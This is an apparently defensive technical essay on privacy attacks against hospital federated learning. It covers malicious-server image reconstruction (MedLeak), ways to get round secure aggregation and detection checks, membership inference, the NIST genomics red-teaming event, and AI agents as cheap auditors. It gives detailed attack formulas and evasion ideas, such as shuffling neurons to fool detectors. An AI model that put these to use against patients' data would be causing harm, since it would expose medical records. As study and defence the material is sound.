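Limits on batch size and local steps are set on the assumption that a hospital is training an ordinary model. But the server chooses the weights it sends out each round, and in some federations it also supplies the network's design. A malicious server can choose the weights or design so that the hospital's update contains patients' images, which the server can extract with a few subtractions and divisions. Because it doesn't have to search for images that fit the gradient, large batches offer much less protection than they do against an honest-but-curious server.

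*MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack of this kind on hospital federations. The attack recovered hundreds of chest X-rays from a single round with secure aggregation on.

### How an added layer separates the images

MedLeak places two extra fully connected layers in front of the classifier, with a ReLU between them. Every neuron in the first layer has the same weights, 1/d for each of the image's d pixels, so each computes the image's average brightness. The neurons differ only in their biases, which act as thresholds, so a neuron with a low threshold is activated by almost every X-ray and one with a high threshold only by the brightest. The second layer applies the same weights to each of these neurons' outputs, so an image adds the same amount to the gradient of every neuron it activates.

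Suppose a batch has three images of two pixels each: P (0.2, 0.4), Q (0.7, 0.3) and R (0.9, 0.7). Their average brightnesses are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose also that, after averaging over the batch, P adds 0.1 to the bias gradient of each neuron it activates, Q adds 0.2 and R adds 0.3.

| Neuron | Threshold | Activated by | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | P, Q, R | 0.43, 0.31 | 0.6 |
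| 2 | 0.4 | Q, R | 0.41, 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | R | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.3 |

Dividing neuron 1's weight gradients by its bias gradient, as for a single linear neuron, gives a blend of all three images. But neurons 1 and 2 differ only by P. Subtracting one row from the other leaves weight gradients of 0.02 and 0.04 and a bias gradient of 0.1, and the division then returns P exactly: 0.2 and 0.4. Subtracting neuron 3 from neuron 2 returns Q in the same way, and neuron 3 alone gives R. In general,

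x = (g_w(j) − g_w(j+1)) / (g_b(j) − g_b(j+1))

where g_w(j) and g_b(j) are the weight and bias gradients of neuron j, and x is the one image whose brightness lies between the thresholds of neurons j and j+1.

If two images fall between the same thresholds, the server recovers a blend of both. It therefore uses the brightness of similar X-rays it already has to space the thresholds so that each band should receive an equal share of the images. Even then, the images do not fall evenly across the bands. With 100 images and 100 equally likely bands, an image is alone in its band only about 37% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 2,000 neurons. Shi and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that the server perfectly recovers every image if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are images.

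### How the server removes the other hospitals from the sum

MedLeak gets around secure aggregation by sending the target hospital the sorting layer and the other hospitals a version with every threshold set to the top of the brightness range. No neuron in that version responds to a normal image, so the other hospitals add nothing to the sum for this layer.

In the first inserted layer, the sum contains only the target's contribution, and the server needs only that layer to recover the images. The rest of the network still receives a constant input and can still produce gradients, so Shi and colleagues are not quite right that the other hospitals' entire updates become zero.

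In the five-hospital example, the server could target E by sending the zeroed layer to A, B, C and D. E's share of the average is only 0.006, but this factor scales E's weight and bias gradients equally, so it cancels when the server divides one by the other. The server therefore recovers E's images as clearly as it would recover A's if it targeted A.

### What MedLeak recovered

Shi and colleagues simulated five clients, including the target, and had each run five local training steps. The server set its thresholds using a random tenth of each dataset's training images, then attacked images from the separate test set. An image counted as recovered if its reconstruction had a PSNR above 20 and an SSIM above 0.9.

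In tests on a public collection of chest X-rays at 224 × 224 pixels, the attack recovered 95.1% of 100 images in about six seconds and 81.0% of 500 in just under ten. On brain MRI scans, the corresponding rates were 96.2% and 79.6%. The average PSNR for the 100 X-rays was about 121 decibels, compared with 16.4 for the diffusion-based search described earlier. At 121 decibels, the copy is practically exact, including small marks and notations on the film, so it shows the patient's own X-ray rather than a typical one.

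Raising the number of clients from five to 25 made no difference, and raising the number of local epochs from one to nine reduced recovery only slightly. Local training moves the thresholds, which should blur the bands, but a server can design the layer so that they move very little. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robbing the Fed* with a modified layer and a low learning rate. They spread 64 photographs over eight local steps and still obtained an identification score of about 70%. Hospital E's 35 steps, which gave it real protection against an honest-but-curious server, may therefore do little against a server that alters the model.

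For text, MedLeak inserts its layers after the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers. The server recovers these numbers and finds the word that matches them most closely. With medical abstracts of up to 200 words, MedLeak recovered 93.8% of 20 abstracts and 75.5% of 100, counting an abstract as recovered if fewer than 5% of its words were wrong. The test shows that the method works on medical language, but it used no individual's clinical notes; the example Shi and colleagues print summarises a study of 350 patients.

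Most of MedLeak's components come from earlier work. Fowl and colleagues introduced the brightness-sorting layer and used a two-band version to extract one photograph from an average over 16,384. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) proposed "trap weights", which make a neuron respond to very few records so that its gradient often contains only one. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how to defeat secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. MedLeak combines the sorting layer with Pasquini and colleagues' method of silencing the other clients, and adds the tests on medical data.

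### Would a hospital accept the extra layer?

A client often cannot load a layer that the server has added to the model. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that in common machine-learning frameworks a client loads the server's weights into a network it has already defined. If the weights include a layer that the client's network lacks, the software either stops with an error or ignores the extra weights. In both cases MedLeak fails, even if no one has checked for it.

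This protection fails if the server also supplies the code that defines the network, because the hospital's software then builds the altered network and finds no mismatch. Shi and colleagues have such a case in mind, since their attacker is a participant who starts the project and runs its server. The code-loading flaw in MONAI's federated client shows that hospital software can accept code from the server in this way.

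Even then, the layer's size makes it easy to notice. For 224 × 224 pixel images, each neuron in the first inserted layer has 50,176 weights, and the second layer needs about as many per neuron to turn the result back into an image. A hundred neurons would add about ten million weights, roughly doubling the size of a ResNet-18, and 2,000 would add about 200 million. Comparing the size of the model file with last week's would reveal the change. But to recover only one patient's image, a server can use Fowl and colleagues' two-band version, which adds only about 1% to a ResNet-18.

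The server also does not need to add layers if the agreed network already has large fully connected layers in a suitable place. A ResNet with five outputs does not, so the remaining option is to turn its convolutions into copying operations that pass the image through to the end. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023), this requires altering about 98% of a ResNet-18's weights by hand, and the network's downsampling still shrinks the image.

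### Does the server have suitable data?

For chest X-rays, the server almost certainly has the information it needs to set the thresholds. It needs only the distribution of brightness, which it can estimate from a fairly small sample, and Shi and colleagues call this requirement trivial because large public collections exist. However, their thresholds came from the same collection as the images they attacked. If a hospital used different equipment or exposure settings, its images would crowd into some brightness bands and leave others empty. More of the recovered images would then be blends, but any image alone in its band would still leak.

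A hospital might try to prevent the sorting by rescaling every X-ray to the same average brightness. This would stop the version in MedLeak, but Fowl and colleagues note that the server can sort by any other weighted sum of the pixels instead. Shi and colleagues suggest mixing in many decoy images so that more images fall in each band, but acknowledge that the decoys could harm the model.

Newer attacks do not need representative data. Diana and colleagues assume only that the server knows the range of the input values, and *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) includes a variant that sets the biases without auxiliary data. Both assume that the client returns the gradient from a single step, which clients in most hospital federations do not do. Since the server needs so little information about a hospital's images, withholding it is a poor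 defence, and it is more useful to ask whether the hospital can recognise an altered model.

### The dispute over detection

Garov and colleagues argued in 2023 that clients could detect every earlier attack of this kind. Attacks such as Fowl and colleagues' leave unnatural patterns in the weights. Others suppress the gradients of all images but one, which shows up in the gradients themselves. To detect the second kind, they proposed a measure called D-SNR. For each layer, it divides the size of the largest single-image gradient by the summed sizes of all the others:

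D-SNR = max ‖gᵢ‖ / (Σ ‖gᵢ‖ − max ‖gᵢ‖)

In a batch of 32 images with equally large gradients, this ratio is 1/31, or about 0.03. If one image supplies the entire gradient, the ratio is infinite. The client computes the ratio for every layer and takes the highest.

They then built an attack, SEER, to pass both checks. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder instead of setting weights by hand. The decoder learns to cancel the gradients of all images except one with a chosen property, such as the brightest in the batch, and to rebuild that image. This separation happens in the decoder, which the client never sees. SEER recovered a good copy of one image in 88% to 99% of batches of up to 512 small photographs. A version trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles worked on 98% of batches of skin-lesion images, so a server may not need medical data. Under secure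 aggregation with four or eight clients, the rate fell to between 41% and 53%.

Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on conditions that real federations seldom meet. Its high success rate relies on batch normalization, which they call outdated. That argument is weak for hospitals, because ResNet and DenseNet are common in medical imaging and both normally use it. Their stronger argument is that SEER reads the gradient from a single step, whereas federated averaging takes many steps, each of which overwrites some of the server's changes to the model.

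They conclude that such attacks cannot be both highly effective and stealthy, and "do not constitute a serious threat" in practice. Their experimental evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the detection results they report are for an older attack that zeroes most of the last layer, for which D-SNR was already infinite.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from four attacks whose designers had claimed they were stealthy. In two of them, including an earlier attack by Shi's group that applies the sorting method to a classifier's own layers, the server sets weights by hand inside the existing network. Both make neurons copies, or scaled copies, of one another, which ordinary training almost never does. The other two are SEER and Geminio, which lets the server describe in words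 which images it wants, then raises the loss on matching images so that they dominate the gradient. Neither leaves this pattern of copied neurons, but when the server substituted a model made for either attack in round 150, accuracy on the client's own data collapsed.

Attack designers keep looking for ways around such checks. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Gradient Puppeteer*, train the shared model so that every image in the batch leaks about equally and no gradient dominates. They report a 45% improvement in stealth, but they measure it by D-SNR, which Carletti and colleagues consider inadequate. *ARES* (2026) attacks large batches without changing the architecture. *MAUI* (2025) targets federations that train only the last layer, as FLIP's British–Thai run did, and its designers require the weights they send to pass an anomaly check.

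The evidence favours Wang and Li on attacks with hand-set weights, provided that hospitals check for them. The evidence is less clear for trained attacks, because anyone who controls the server and knows a hospital's test can train a model to pass it.

### Four checks, in order

**Signing an agreed architecture.** Before the first round, the hospitals should sign a file that lists every layer, its size and its activation function, the training settings, and which weights may leave the hospital. Each hospital then builds the network from its own copy of the code and accepts only numbers from the server. Its software should stop and raise an alarm at any mismatch, because silently ignoring an extra layer would block the attack without alerting anyone. This check catches MedLeak and every other attack that adds a layer, but it misses attacks that change only the weights. Signing the settings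 also prevents the server from switching to the single step that SEER needs.

**Hospitals can compare the models they received.** Each hospital computes a hash of its received weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and signs it. Pasquini and colleagues proposed this comparison for federations in which all messages pass through the server. The signatures prevent the server from replacing one hospital's hash with another. They worried about the extra round of communication, but this is mainly a problem with thousands of phones that go offline. Five hospitals can exchange their hashes through a channel that the server does not control.

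If the hashes differ, no client should train. Comparing hashes provides a second way to detect MedLeak's zeroed layers. It also detects a subtler attack by Pasquini and colleagues, which plants a detector for one known image in the target's model and suppresses two parameters in everyone else's. With this attack, an attacker could tell with about 99% accuracy whether the image was in a batch of up to 128. The other clients would be unlikely to notice two missing gradients, but their hashes would not match the target's.

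Hash comparison misses a bad model that the server sends to everyone. Without secure aggregation, the server already sees each update separately, so it has no reason to send different models to different clients. The comparison is also useless in a round to which the server has invited only E, so the signed settings should include a minimum number of participants. Some forms of secure aggregation can enforce similar rules automatically. Pasquini and colleagues suggest one that produces a usable sum only if all the models match. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes another that releases each number in the sum only if enough honest clients contributed to it.

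**Inspecting the weights and gradients.** Carletti and colleagues' program checks each fully connected layer for neurons that resemble one another, weights with too little variety, and biases that are sorted or evenly spaced. Shi and colleagues argue that an attack in the first round would be hard to distinguish from random starting weights. This seems wrong for MedLeak itself, because it gives hundreds of neurons identical values, which random starting weights would not do.

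To avoid detection, a server could shuffle the neurons and add random ones, as Fowl and colleagues suggest. Shuffling defeats the test for sorted biases, and the random neurons raise the average difference between neurons, the quantity Carletti and colleagues measure. Searching for any pair of neurons that are copies or multiples of each other would be harder to evade. For convolutions, Garov and colleagues recommend looking for filters with a single nonzero entry, which copy the image instead of extracting features from it.

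After local training, but before anything leaves the hospital, the software should also check the gradients. A layer with no gradient suggests that the server is silencing this hospital to expose another one. The target's own gradients would not show this sign, so the silenced hospitals have to report it. A high D-SNR shows that one image dominates the batch. Garov and colleagues found that honest models, particularly overfitted ones, occasionally score high too, but they consider the warning useful because the image is exposed either way. However, D-SNR does not detect SEER or the sorting layer, for which Wang and Li measured values close to zero.

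**Run a test batch before training on patients.** The hospital runs the new model and its own saved model from the last round it joined on the same labelled X-rays, then compares the losses. Carletti and colleagues look for four warning signs:

- a much higher maximum loss
- many images far above the old average
- a heavier tail of high losses
- a sharp rise in variability

They suggest rejecting the model if at least two appear. Wang and Li instead run five trial steps on 128 images and look for abnormal changes in selected layers, which takes less than a second on a desktop graphics card. Public X-rays are suitable for a first test, but the hospital should repeat the test on some of its own X-rays, because Geminio raises the loss only on images that match the server's request. The hospital sends nothing to the server during either test.

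The loss comparison is the best available check for SEER and Geminio. It can miss an alteration that barely affects accuracy, such as Pasquini and colleagues' planted detector, and no one has shown that it catches Xiang and colleagues' attack. It could also raise false alarms at E, where an unaltered average dominated by A and B may fit E's patients badly. E should therefore set its thresholds from several rounds of normal training.

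In the first round, the hospitals have no earlier model to compare with, but they can generate the starting weights themselves from an agreed random seed or start from a public model whose hash they have all checked. In later rounds, they could compute the new shared model themselves from a sum they can verify, so the server would not choose the weights. Hardware that proves which code the server is running has a similar purpose.

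When a check fails, the hospital should withhold its update and keep a copy of the received model as evidence. In Carletti and colleagues' procedure, the client also notifies the server. If the hospital suspects the server, it should tell the other hospitals first.

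## Measuring whether a patient's presence in the training data can be inferred

Even if a server sends out an unaltered model and cannot reconstruct any X-rays, it may still be able to infer whose X-rays a hospital used for training. This is called membership inference, and it is possible because networks usually fit their training records slightly better than similar records they were not trained on. An attacker can look for signs of this difference in the finished model, in each round's shared model, or in one hospital's updates.

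### When membership reveals a diagnosis

Knowing that a patient is in the training data reveals their diagnosis when everyone in the data has the same disease, as at hospital E if it is a tuberculosis clinic. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that calculates the right dose of a medicine for one disease.

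Membership risk is what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everybody else, a distinction Shokri and colleagues draw. A useful model can't avoid revealing some things about people outside its training data. If the classifier learns that a certain shadow usually means tuberculosis, a doctor can suspect the disease in anyone with that shadow, including people whom none of the five hospitals ever treated.

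The attacker needs the patient's record, which is harder to get for some kinds of data than for others. For X-rays, the attacker normally needs the same image that the hospital used, which might come from a stolen archive or from another hospital that treated the patient. A genome barely changes over a lifetime, so a sample from a family-history website could match the one in a hospital's cancer study.

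### From a loss threshold to the likelihood-ratio attack

In the simplest attack, the attacker runs a patient's record through the model and computes the loss. For a classifier this is ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 0.60 gives 0.51. The attacker infers that the record was in the training data if its loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) credits this method to Yeom and colleagues.

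A single threshold for all patients works poorly because some X-rays are easier than others. A clear, typical image gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and an unusual one can get a high loss even if the model did train on it.

Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which are imitations of the target model that the attacker trains on other data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can use the shadow models' outputs to train a classifier that separates members of the training data from non-members. They then apply this classifier to the target model's output for the patient in question. The data for the shadow models can come from population statistics, a noisy copy of the real data, or the target model itself, if the attacker searches for artificial records that it classifies confidently. On hospital discharge records from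 Texas, the attack was more than 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Against models that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 shopping records, median accuracy was 94%.

Carlini and colleagues developed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which uses shadow models to set a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains some shadow models with the patient's record and some without it, and notes the loss on that record each time. LiRA assumes that each group of losses follows a bell curve, so a mean and a variance describe it. The attacker then computes the target model's loss on the record and compares how likely that loss is under the two curves:

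Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the record) / p(ℓ | trained without it)

Here are two invented X-rays. The losses have a standard deviation of 0.02 for the clear image and 0.20 for the unusual one.

| X-ray | Mean loss without it | Mean loss with it | Observed loss | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, normal chest | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 1.0 |
| Unusual pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.4 |

A single loss threshold of 0.3 would flag the clear X-ray and miss the unusual one. The ratio shows that the clear X-ray's low loss is no evidence either way, while the unusual X-ray's loss is about seven times as likely if the model trained on it as if it did not. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also concludes that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves membership inference.

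If both curves are right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test based on the loss finds more members at the same rate of false accusations. The attack may do worse if the losses don't follow a bell curve, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models.

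That condition can be hard to meet. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models to show how losses vary from record to record. An attacker also needs data that resembles the hospital's. A server in a chest X-ray federation knows the training settings and can download public X-rays, so its main obstacle would be computing time. For a rare disease, the server may not find enough similar data.

### Why average accuracy misleads

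Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes a few people, while the second is practically useless.

They found a similar problem when they tested the loss threshold on an image classifier. The classifier had trained on 25,000 small photographs, and another 25,000 served as non-members. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely to be members. It correctly identified all of the 1% with the highest losses as non-members. An attacker who can only confirm that people were absent from the data poses little threat to patients.

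Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The auditor sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of non-members as members, then measures the share of members it correctly identifies. At 0.1%, the loss-threshold attack identified no members. LiRA succeeded about ten times as often as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

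Many studies instead report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC covers every threshold, including those at which the attack wrongly labels most non-members as members, so an attack can have a high AUC without ever identifying anyone with confidence.

### What the server gains from each hospital's updates

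Without secure aggregation, the server sees every version of the shared model and every hospital's separate update, while someone who queries the finished model sees only its outputs. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues showed that federated models are not inherently more resistant to membership inference than centrally trained ones, and that separate updates give an attacker more information. *Res-MIA* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) notes that Nasr and colleagues also described active attacks, in which the server or a participant interferes with training to make membership easier to infer.

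A server can also track the model's loss on a patient's record over time. A hospital trains on the same patients round after round, so the loss on their records tends to fall further than the loss on records outside the training data. In tests reported in *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this gap widened significantly after 60 rounds. They argue that defences against overfitting fall short because they mainly protect the final model, while the server can use the models from every round.

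Their work also affects how an auditor should choose non-members. The shared model has also learned from patients of the federation's other hospitals, so they are harder to distinguish from members than outsiders are. An audit that uses only outsiders as non-members will therefore overstate the server's ability to tell which hospital a patient attended. However, if only some hospitals use defenses, the difference in training can make their patients easier to distinguish from those of the undefended hospitals.

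An attack called FedMIA works directly on the separate updates. As Raggio and colleagues describe it, the server takes three steps:

1. It computes the gradient that the candidate record produces at the current shared weights, then measures how well this gradient's direction matches each hospital's weight change. A record that a hospital trained on helped to push the weights, so it should match better.
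2. It treats the other hospitals' scores as examples of non-membership and fits a bell curve to them, leaving out unusually high scores.
3. It finds where the target hospital's score falls on that curve.

Suppose the other hospitals' scores average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and hospital E scores 0.05. E's score is three standard deviations above the average, higher than about 99.9% of a normal distribution, so the server would conclude that E trained on the record. The server needs no shadow models because it can compare E with the other hospitals. E's small size probably makes it an easier target than A.

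### Testing a brain-scan federation

Raggio and colleagues ran FedMIA on a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Radiotherapy teams use CT to calculate doses, so a good synthetic scan can spare the patient a real CT scan. Four centres each had data from 14 to 29 patients and used roughly 10 to 20 of them for training. They trained the model for 20 rounds of one epoch each, in batches of eight image slices.

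The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 across the four centres. The team concluded that the server could reliably identify which scans a centre had used.

Raggio and colleagues also attempted gradient inversion in the same federation, and it largely failed. The attacker worked from a single slice instead of the usual eight and ran 30,000 search iterations, but recovered only the rough shape of a head, with a structural similarity of about 0.16 to the original. They consider this setting, which favoured the attacker, an upper bound on the risk. But they used the original 2019 search by Zhu, Liu and Han, without the image priors of later attacks, so a better-equipped server might recover more. A hospital that passes an image-reconstruction audit still needs a separate membership test.

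The high AUC values have several caveats. The attacker had the original MRI and CT images, and each candidate was a batch of slices, not a patient. Raggio and colleagues don't report a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate or specify where the non-member scans came from. If those scans came from other centres, the AUC may partly reflect differences in scanners and image resolution rather than the presence of individual patients in the training data. A test using held-out patients from the target centre as non-members would help separate these two effects.

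With secure aggregation, the AUC fell to between 0.23 and 0.56. Raggio and colleagues call these values near random, but 0.23 is well below 0.5, and an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77. The low value is probably due to chance, since the slices come from a handful of patients and are not independent, but a repeat with more patients could confirm this.

Secure aggregation also leaves the finished model exposed to anyone who can query it. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki attacked the final shared model of ten simulated clients, a ResNet-18 for small photographs. They lowered each photograph's resolution in five steps and measured how far the model's confidence fell, expecting a larger fall for images it had trained on. This gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a loss threshold. The differences between steps cancel in their formula, so the score depends only on the first and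 last confidence values, and by the last step the photograph is a single flat colour. At the setting that found 80% of members, the attack also wrongly labelled 19% of non-members as members. No one has shown that it works on X-rays.

### The NIST genomics red-teaming event

NIST (2025), the American standards agency, invited the public to attack federated models it had trained on genomic data. It wanted to test how well differential privacy protects such data when the central server is untrusted and possibly compromised. NIST used soybean and dog genomes in place of human DNA. For each species, contestants could attempt membership inference and reconstruction.

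In the soybean membership problem, four clients trained networks to predict the colour of a plant's seed coat from its gene variants. NIST provided one version without differential privacy, one with an epsilon of 200 and one with an epsilon of 10, where a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Contestants played the part of the server and could query each client's model but not see its weights or gradients. They also received some records that might have been in the training data and others that were not. NIST gave everyone the membership list for Client 4, as if that client had colluded with the server.

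The test consisted of 73 challenge records. For each one, contestants had to name the client that had trained on it or answer that none had. NIST scored entries by total accuracy and counted the best of up to three attempts at each leaderboard update. In its own membership inference contest, the Vector Institute ranked entries by their true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate, which better measures how well an attack identifies members with confidence.

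Mitchell (2025), writing for the organisers in *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, reported that most teams re-identified 20–30% of the records, even with differential privacy. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports that random assignment would get about 26% right, so most teams probably did no better than chance.

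The entry by de Carvalho Bertoli did better, ranking first for the versions with no noise and with an epsilon of 200. Contestants had too few records to train reliable shadow models, as each client had at most 95 possible members. The attack instead trained seven simple classifiers to guess membership from a model's output probabilities. An eighth classifier, trained with Client 4's membership list as labels, combined their guesses with the loss. The attack then used known non-members from the other clients to help adapt the eighth classifier to those clients' models.

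| Privacy level | Challenge records correct | Client 4 members found, at most 1% false positives | Client 4 members found, at most 3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.4% (39 of 73) | 46.2% (6 of 13) | 100% (13 of 13) |
| Epsilon 200 | 38.4% (28 of 73) | 30.8% (4 of 13) | 38.5% (5 of 13) |
| Epsilon 10 | 24.7% (18 of 73) | 0% | 0% |

The challenge scores include Client 4's records, whose answers contestants already had. The true-positive rates come from a separate test on Client 4 alone, with 13 members and 103 non-members. One false positive among 103 non-members is a rate of 0.97%, so a 1% limit allows only one.

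Without noise in the model, a simplified version of LiRA found 12 of the 13 members, twice as many as the combined attack did at the 1% limit. At an epsilon of 200, it found none. Combining several signals therefore seems to help once the model contains noise. The simplified version used no shadow models, so its failure does not show that the full LiRA would fail too.

The noise also made the model less accurate. In de Carvalho Bertoli's simulation of more typical federated training, accuracy on seed colour after 50 rounds was about 93% without noise and 80–85% at an epsilon of 200. At an epsilon of 10 it was between 16% and 47%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four colours.

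### How often an accusation is right

A true-positive rate of 30.8% does not mean that 30.8% of accusations are correct. That share also depends on how many of the people under suspicion are members. If π is the proportion of members among the candidates, then

share correct = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people with a true-positive rate of 30.8% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

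| | 1 in 10 is a member | 1 in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members among the 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Members correctly accused | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| Non-members wrongly accused | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 77% | 24% |

An attacker who starts with a short list of likely patients can therefore do much more harm than one who tests a whole city. If hospital E is a tuberculosis clinic, even raising the attacker's estimate that a person was treated there from 1% to 24% is harmful. When one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attack that found every member at a 10% false-positive rate, the level in the Vector Institute's contest, would still be right about only 9% of the people it flagged.

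De Carvalho Bertoli warns against treating the 30.8% as a precise estimate, since each member found changes the rate by 7.7 percentage points. With four members found out of 13, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 58%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because one mistake in 103 is consistent with a true rate of about 5%. At that rate, the shares in the table would fall from 77% to about 40% and from 24% to about 6%.

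### Why NIST reached a bleaker conclusion

NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) summarises the event differently. Christine Task of Knexus Research, one of the project's partners, reported that the models with epsilon 10, epsilon 200 and no noise resisted the most successful membership attacks about equally well. The best attack on the most vulnerable client had a success rate of 80%. While preparing the models, the organisers also found that membership attacks could still succeed with much more noise than it took to make a model fail completely at its task.

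In both accounts, membership remained detectable at an epsilon of 200. At an epsilon of 10, de Carvalho Bertoli's attack did no better than chance, but NIST saw no clear gain in resistance. The mathematical guarantee at an epsilon of 10 is too weak to rule out an almost perfect attack, so it cannot resolve this disagreement.

Part of the difference may come from combining the clients' results into a total score. NIST deliberately gave the clients unequal amounts of data, with about 50 individuals at some and 200 at others. An attack could have a high success rate against one client and a much lower total score, so the total might not show that a client remained vulnerable at an epsilon of 10. De Carvalho Bertoli's true-positive rates cover only Client 4, which may not have been the most vulnerable.

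NIST also looked at the most successful attacks, while de Carvalho Bertoli followed one method across the three privacy levels. A different attack might have worked better at an epsilon of 10. If one did, it either worked on only some clients or was not among the eight entries that de Carvalho Bertoli compares, because none of those got more than 27.4% of the challenge records right at that level.

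The samples are too small to rule out either account. The drop from 39 correct answers without noise to 28 at an epsilon of 200 is not statistically significant under the simple test that de Carvalho Bertoli uses to compare entries, although the drop from 39 to 18 at an epsilon of 10 is. An attack that finds none of 13 members could still have a true detection rate of up to about 23%. If NIST's 80% refers to the same challenge records, it may be based on only about a dozen correct answers, since 73 records divide into roughly 15 for each client and 15 non-members.

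The protected and unprotected models differed in their training algorithm and normalization method as well as their noise, and only the unprotected ones used batch normalization. All the models trained for 100 epochs on very little data, which encourages memorisation and helps the attacker.

The disagreement about epsilon 10 matters less to a hospital than it seems, because de Carvalho Bertoli's simulated models were close to useless at that level. NIST had required at least 70% accuracy from all but the smallest client, but measured this on the training data, where an overfitted model can score well. Neither account describes a setting that both kept the soybean models useful and reliably hid membership.

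These results may not apply to X-rays. According to NIST, differential privacy works best with many individuals and few measurements for each, while genomic datasets have few individuals and many measurements for each. The five-hospital federation has 32,000 images, so the noise that differential privacy adds may harm its model less. Hospital E has only 200 images, which makes it closer in size to NIST's clients.

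### Reconstructing genes

Reconstruction attacks were less successful. Most of a genome matches a public reference, so an attacker can get most of it right without learning anything about the individual. NIST therefore scored reconstructions on about 30 highly variable genes, which together can single out more than 80% of the individuals in the data. On the soybean data, the attackers' accuracy on these genes was below 10%, with only modest differences between epsilon 5, epsilon 200 and no noise.

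Counting correctly guessed zeros can make an attack's accuracy look alarming. The models represented each gene variant as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so an attack that answered zero everywhere would get three quarters of the values right. When NIST counted correct zeros, accuracy did approach the share of zeros.

On the dog data, resistance to attack was again the same with epsilon 20, epsilon 200 and no noise. NIST then gave the problem separately to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Both used the rule that each group of four contains a single 1, and reduced the number of dimensions. Their accuracy on the identifying genes reached 40%. In a further test, contestants tried to tell whether an update came from data that included a hound, and did no better than chance.

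The improvement to 40% came from better attacks on the same problem, so poor results from the first few attackers are weak evidence that a model is safe.

### What AI agents change about the cost of an audit

AI models are making such attacks easier to build. One NIST contestant, under the name m00c0w, used the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to build what NIST calls a highly successful attack, starting from the event's problem statement and background material.

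*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the cost of a complete audit by an AI agent. Each agent received a patient dataset, a model trained to predict either breast cancer or death in intensive care, and written instructions with pseudocode but no working code. It had to program four security tests, including a membership attack with four shadow models, and write a report. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total in fees to the AI providers, or less than a dollar each.

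| Agent | Successful runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o's failures included stopping before writing the report, submitting an empty file and making an arithmetic mistake in the final score. Stronger models have come out since, so these failures are weak evidence of how well the agents a hospital could use now would perform.

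The perfect scores are weaker evidence on membership inference than they seem. The scoring accepted any membership result within 0.10 of the reference value, on a scale where 1 means the attack does no better than guessing. All six reference values were between 0.965 and 1, so an agent whose broken attack guessed at random would have passed the membership part of every audit. The tests also measured average accuracy, and none of the models came from a federation. Eniolade shows that agents can carry out a specified audit cheaply, but doesn't show that they can find a membership leak.

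Hospital E can fix this with a control, as in its reconstruction audit. Before testing the real model, the agent should check that its attack can identify which X-rays were used to train a deliberately overfitted model, one trained for hundreds of epochs on a few dozen images.

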